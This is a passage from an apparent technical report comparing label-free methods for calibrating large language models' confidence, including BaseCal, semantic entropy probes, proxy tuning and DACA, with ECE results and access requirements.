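2. Run both models on the same questions and answers, and store their final hidden states.
3. Fit a linear function, Wh + b, that turns the post-trained model's hidden state h into an estimate of the base model's.
4. For each new answer, apply this function and feed the result into the base model's output layer to get token probabilities.

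No step requires labels. The two models don't have to be in memory at the same time, since a user can run one after the other and save the hidden states. With hidden states of 8,192 numbers, the linear function would have 67 million parameters, a tiny number compared with the model's own. The post-trained model still writes its answers from its original hidden states, so the quality of the answers doesn't change.

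These are average ECEs over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B:

| Test | Answer's own token probability | ReEval | Proj |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 |

Tan and colleagues report that ReEval lowered ECE by an average of 43% compared with the best label-free alternatives, and Proj lowered it by 35%. But the error was still large on the last three tests, where temperature scaling with labels reached an ECE of about 0.08. Unlike a fitted temperature, Proj kept about the same ECE when they moved it between question sets, although this is less impressive for sets where its ECE was already near 0.3.

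BaseCal reduced calibration error proportionally more in larger models. On TriviaQA, its ReEval variant cut ECE from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.209 to 0.044 for Qwen2.5 72B. The Proj variant reached 0.050 on the 72B model. If the trend continues, BaseCal could work well on models ten times as large, but only where the developer has released the base model.

Tan and colleagues warn that BaseCal may not apply to closed models, because it needs the base model's output layer. ReEval could in principle score a closed model's text with another developer's base model, but that base model would be a surrogate, with a surrogate's weaknesses when the closed model is much more accurate.

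### Probes on hidden states

Probes like the one Kapoor and colleagues trained on graded answers can be tiny. A linear probe on a hidden state of 8,192 numbers has only 8,193 parameters. The model already computes the hidden state when it answers, so using the probe adds almost no computation.

Semantic entropy probes are trained on semantic entropy instead of grades. The entropy is calculated from perhaps ten replies to each training question, and the probe learns to predict whether it is high or low from the hidden state of a single reply. With 2,000 training questions, preparation takes 20,000 replies. Answering 100,000 further questions then takes 100,000 replies, instead of the million needed to sample ten for each.

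Kossen and colleagues introduced these probes in 2024 and tested them on models of up to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the probes transferred to unfamiliar datasets better than probes trained on correctness. One reason may be that a correctness probe can learn which subjects in its training data were hard, which doesn't help with new subjects.

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy will tend to miss the errors that semantic entropy misses, such as a wrong answer that the model gives every time. The probe outputs the chance that the model's answers vary, so converting this into the chance that an answer is right still requires labelled answers. Because each model has its own hidden states, a new release requires a new probe.

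### Tuning a small model instead

Proxy tuning applies the effect of fine-tuning a small model to a large one. The user fine-tunes the small model, measures how its logits change, and adds the change to the large model's logits at every step:

new logits = large model's logits + (tuned small model's logits − original small model's logits).

Suppose the large model's logits give answer A a lead of 3 over answer B, so A's probability is 0.95. Calibration training reduces the small model's lead for A from 2 to 0.5, a change of −1.5. Adding that change to the large model's logits lowers its lead to 1.5 and A's probability to 0.82. The models must share a vocabulary, and the user has to run both the original and the calibrated small model alongside the large one.

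Liu and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 and applied it to Llama 2 70B, but they aimed to improve the large model's performance on tasks, and better performance is little evidence of better calibration. In the example, the change of −1.5 reflects how often the small model is wrong. If the large model is right 95% of the time on such questions, its original confidence was correct and proxy tuning has made it underconfident. Checking this on a large model would require a set of labelled answers, which could also be used to fit an ordinary temperature.

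### How much access each method needs

Open weights don't guarantee access to hidden states. Many people use open models through a hosting company that may return only text or a few log-probabilities. The table gives the least access to the large model that each method needs:

| Method | Access to the large model | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Hidden states and the options' logits | Llama 2 7B |
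| Thermometer, temperature from a smaller relative | The options' log-probabilities | Llama 2 70B |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | Hidden states and logits | Llama 2 13B |
| DACA | The options' log-probabilities | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion |
| BaseCal-ReEval | Text, plus the base model's token probabilities | Qwen2.5 72B |
| BaseCal-Proj | Hidden states, plus the base model's for fitting and its output layer | Qwen2.5 72B |
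| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 70 billion |
| Proxy tuning | Logits | Llama 2 70B, for task performance |

For multiple-choice questions on a hosted model, DACA is the easiest method to try without labels, because a small base model can serve as the reference. For short written answers on a model the user hosts, BaseCal-Proj has better evidence than DACA.

Both methods are riskier for models that reason before they answer, as many of the largest open models do. Luo and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used prompts that asked for an immediate, short answer. A base model that reads a long argument for answer B will likely give B a high probability too, even if the argument is wrong. Showing the base model only the question and the final answer might avoid this, but Tan and colleagues did not study complex reasoning.
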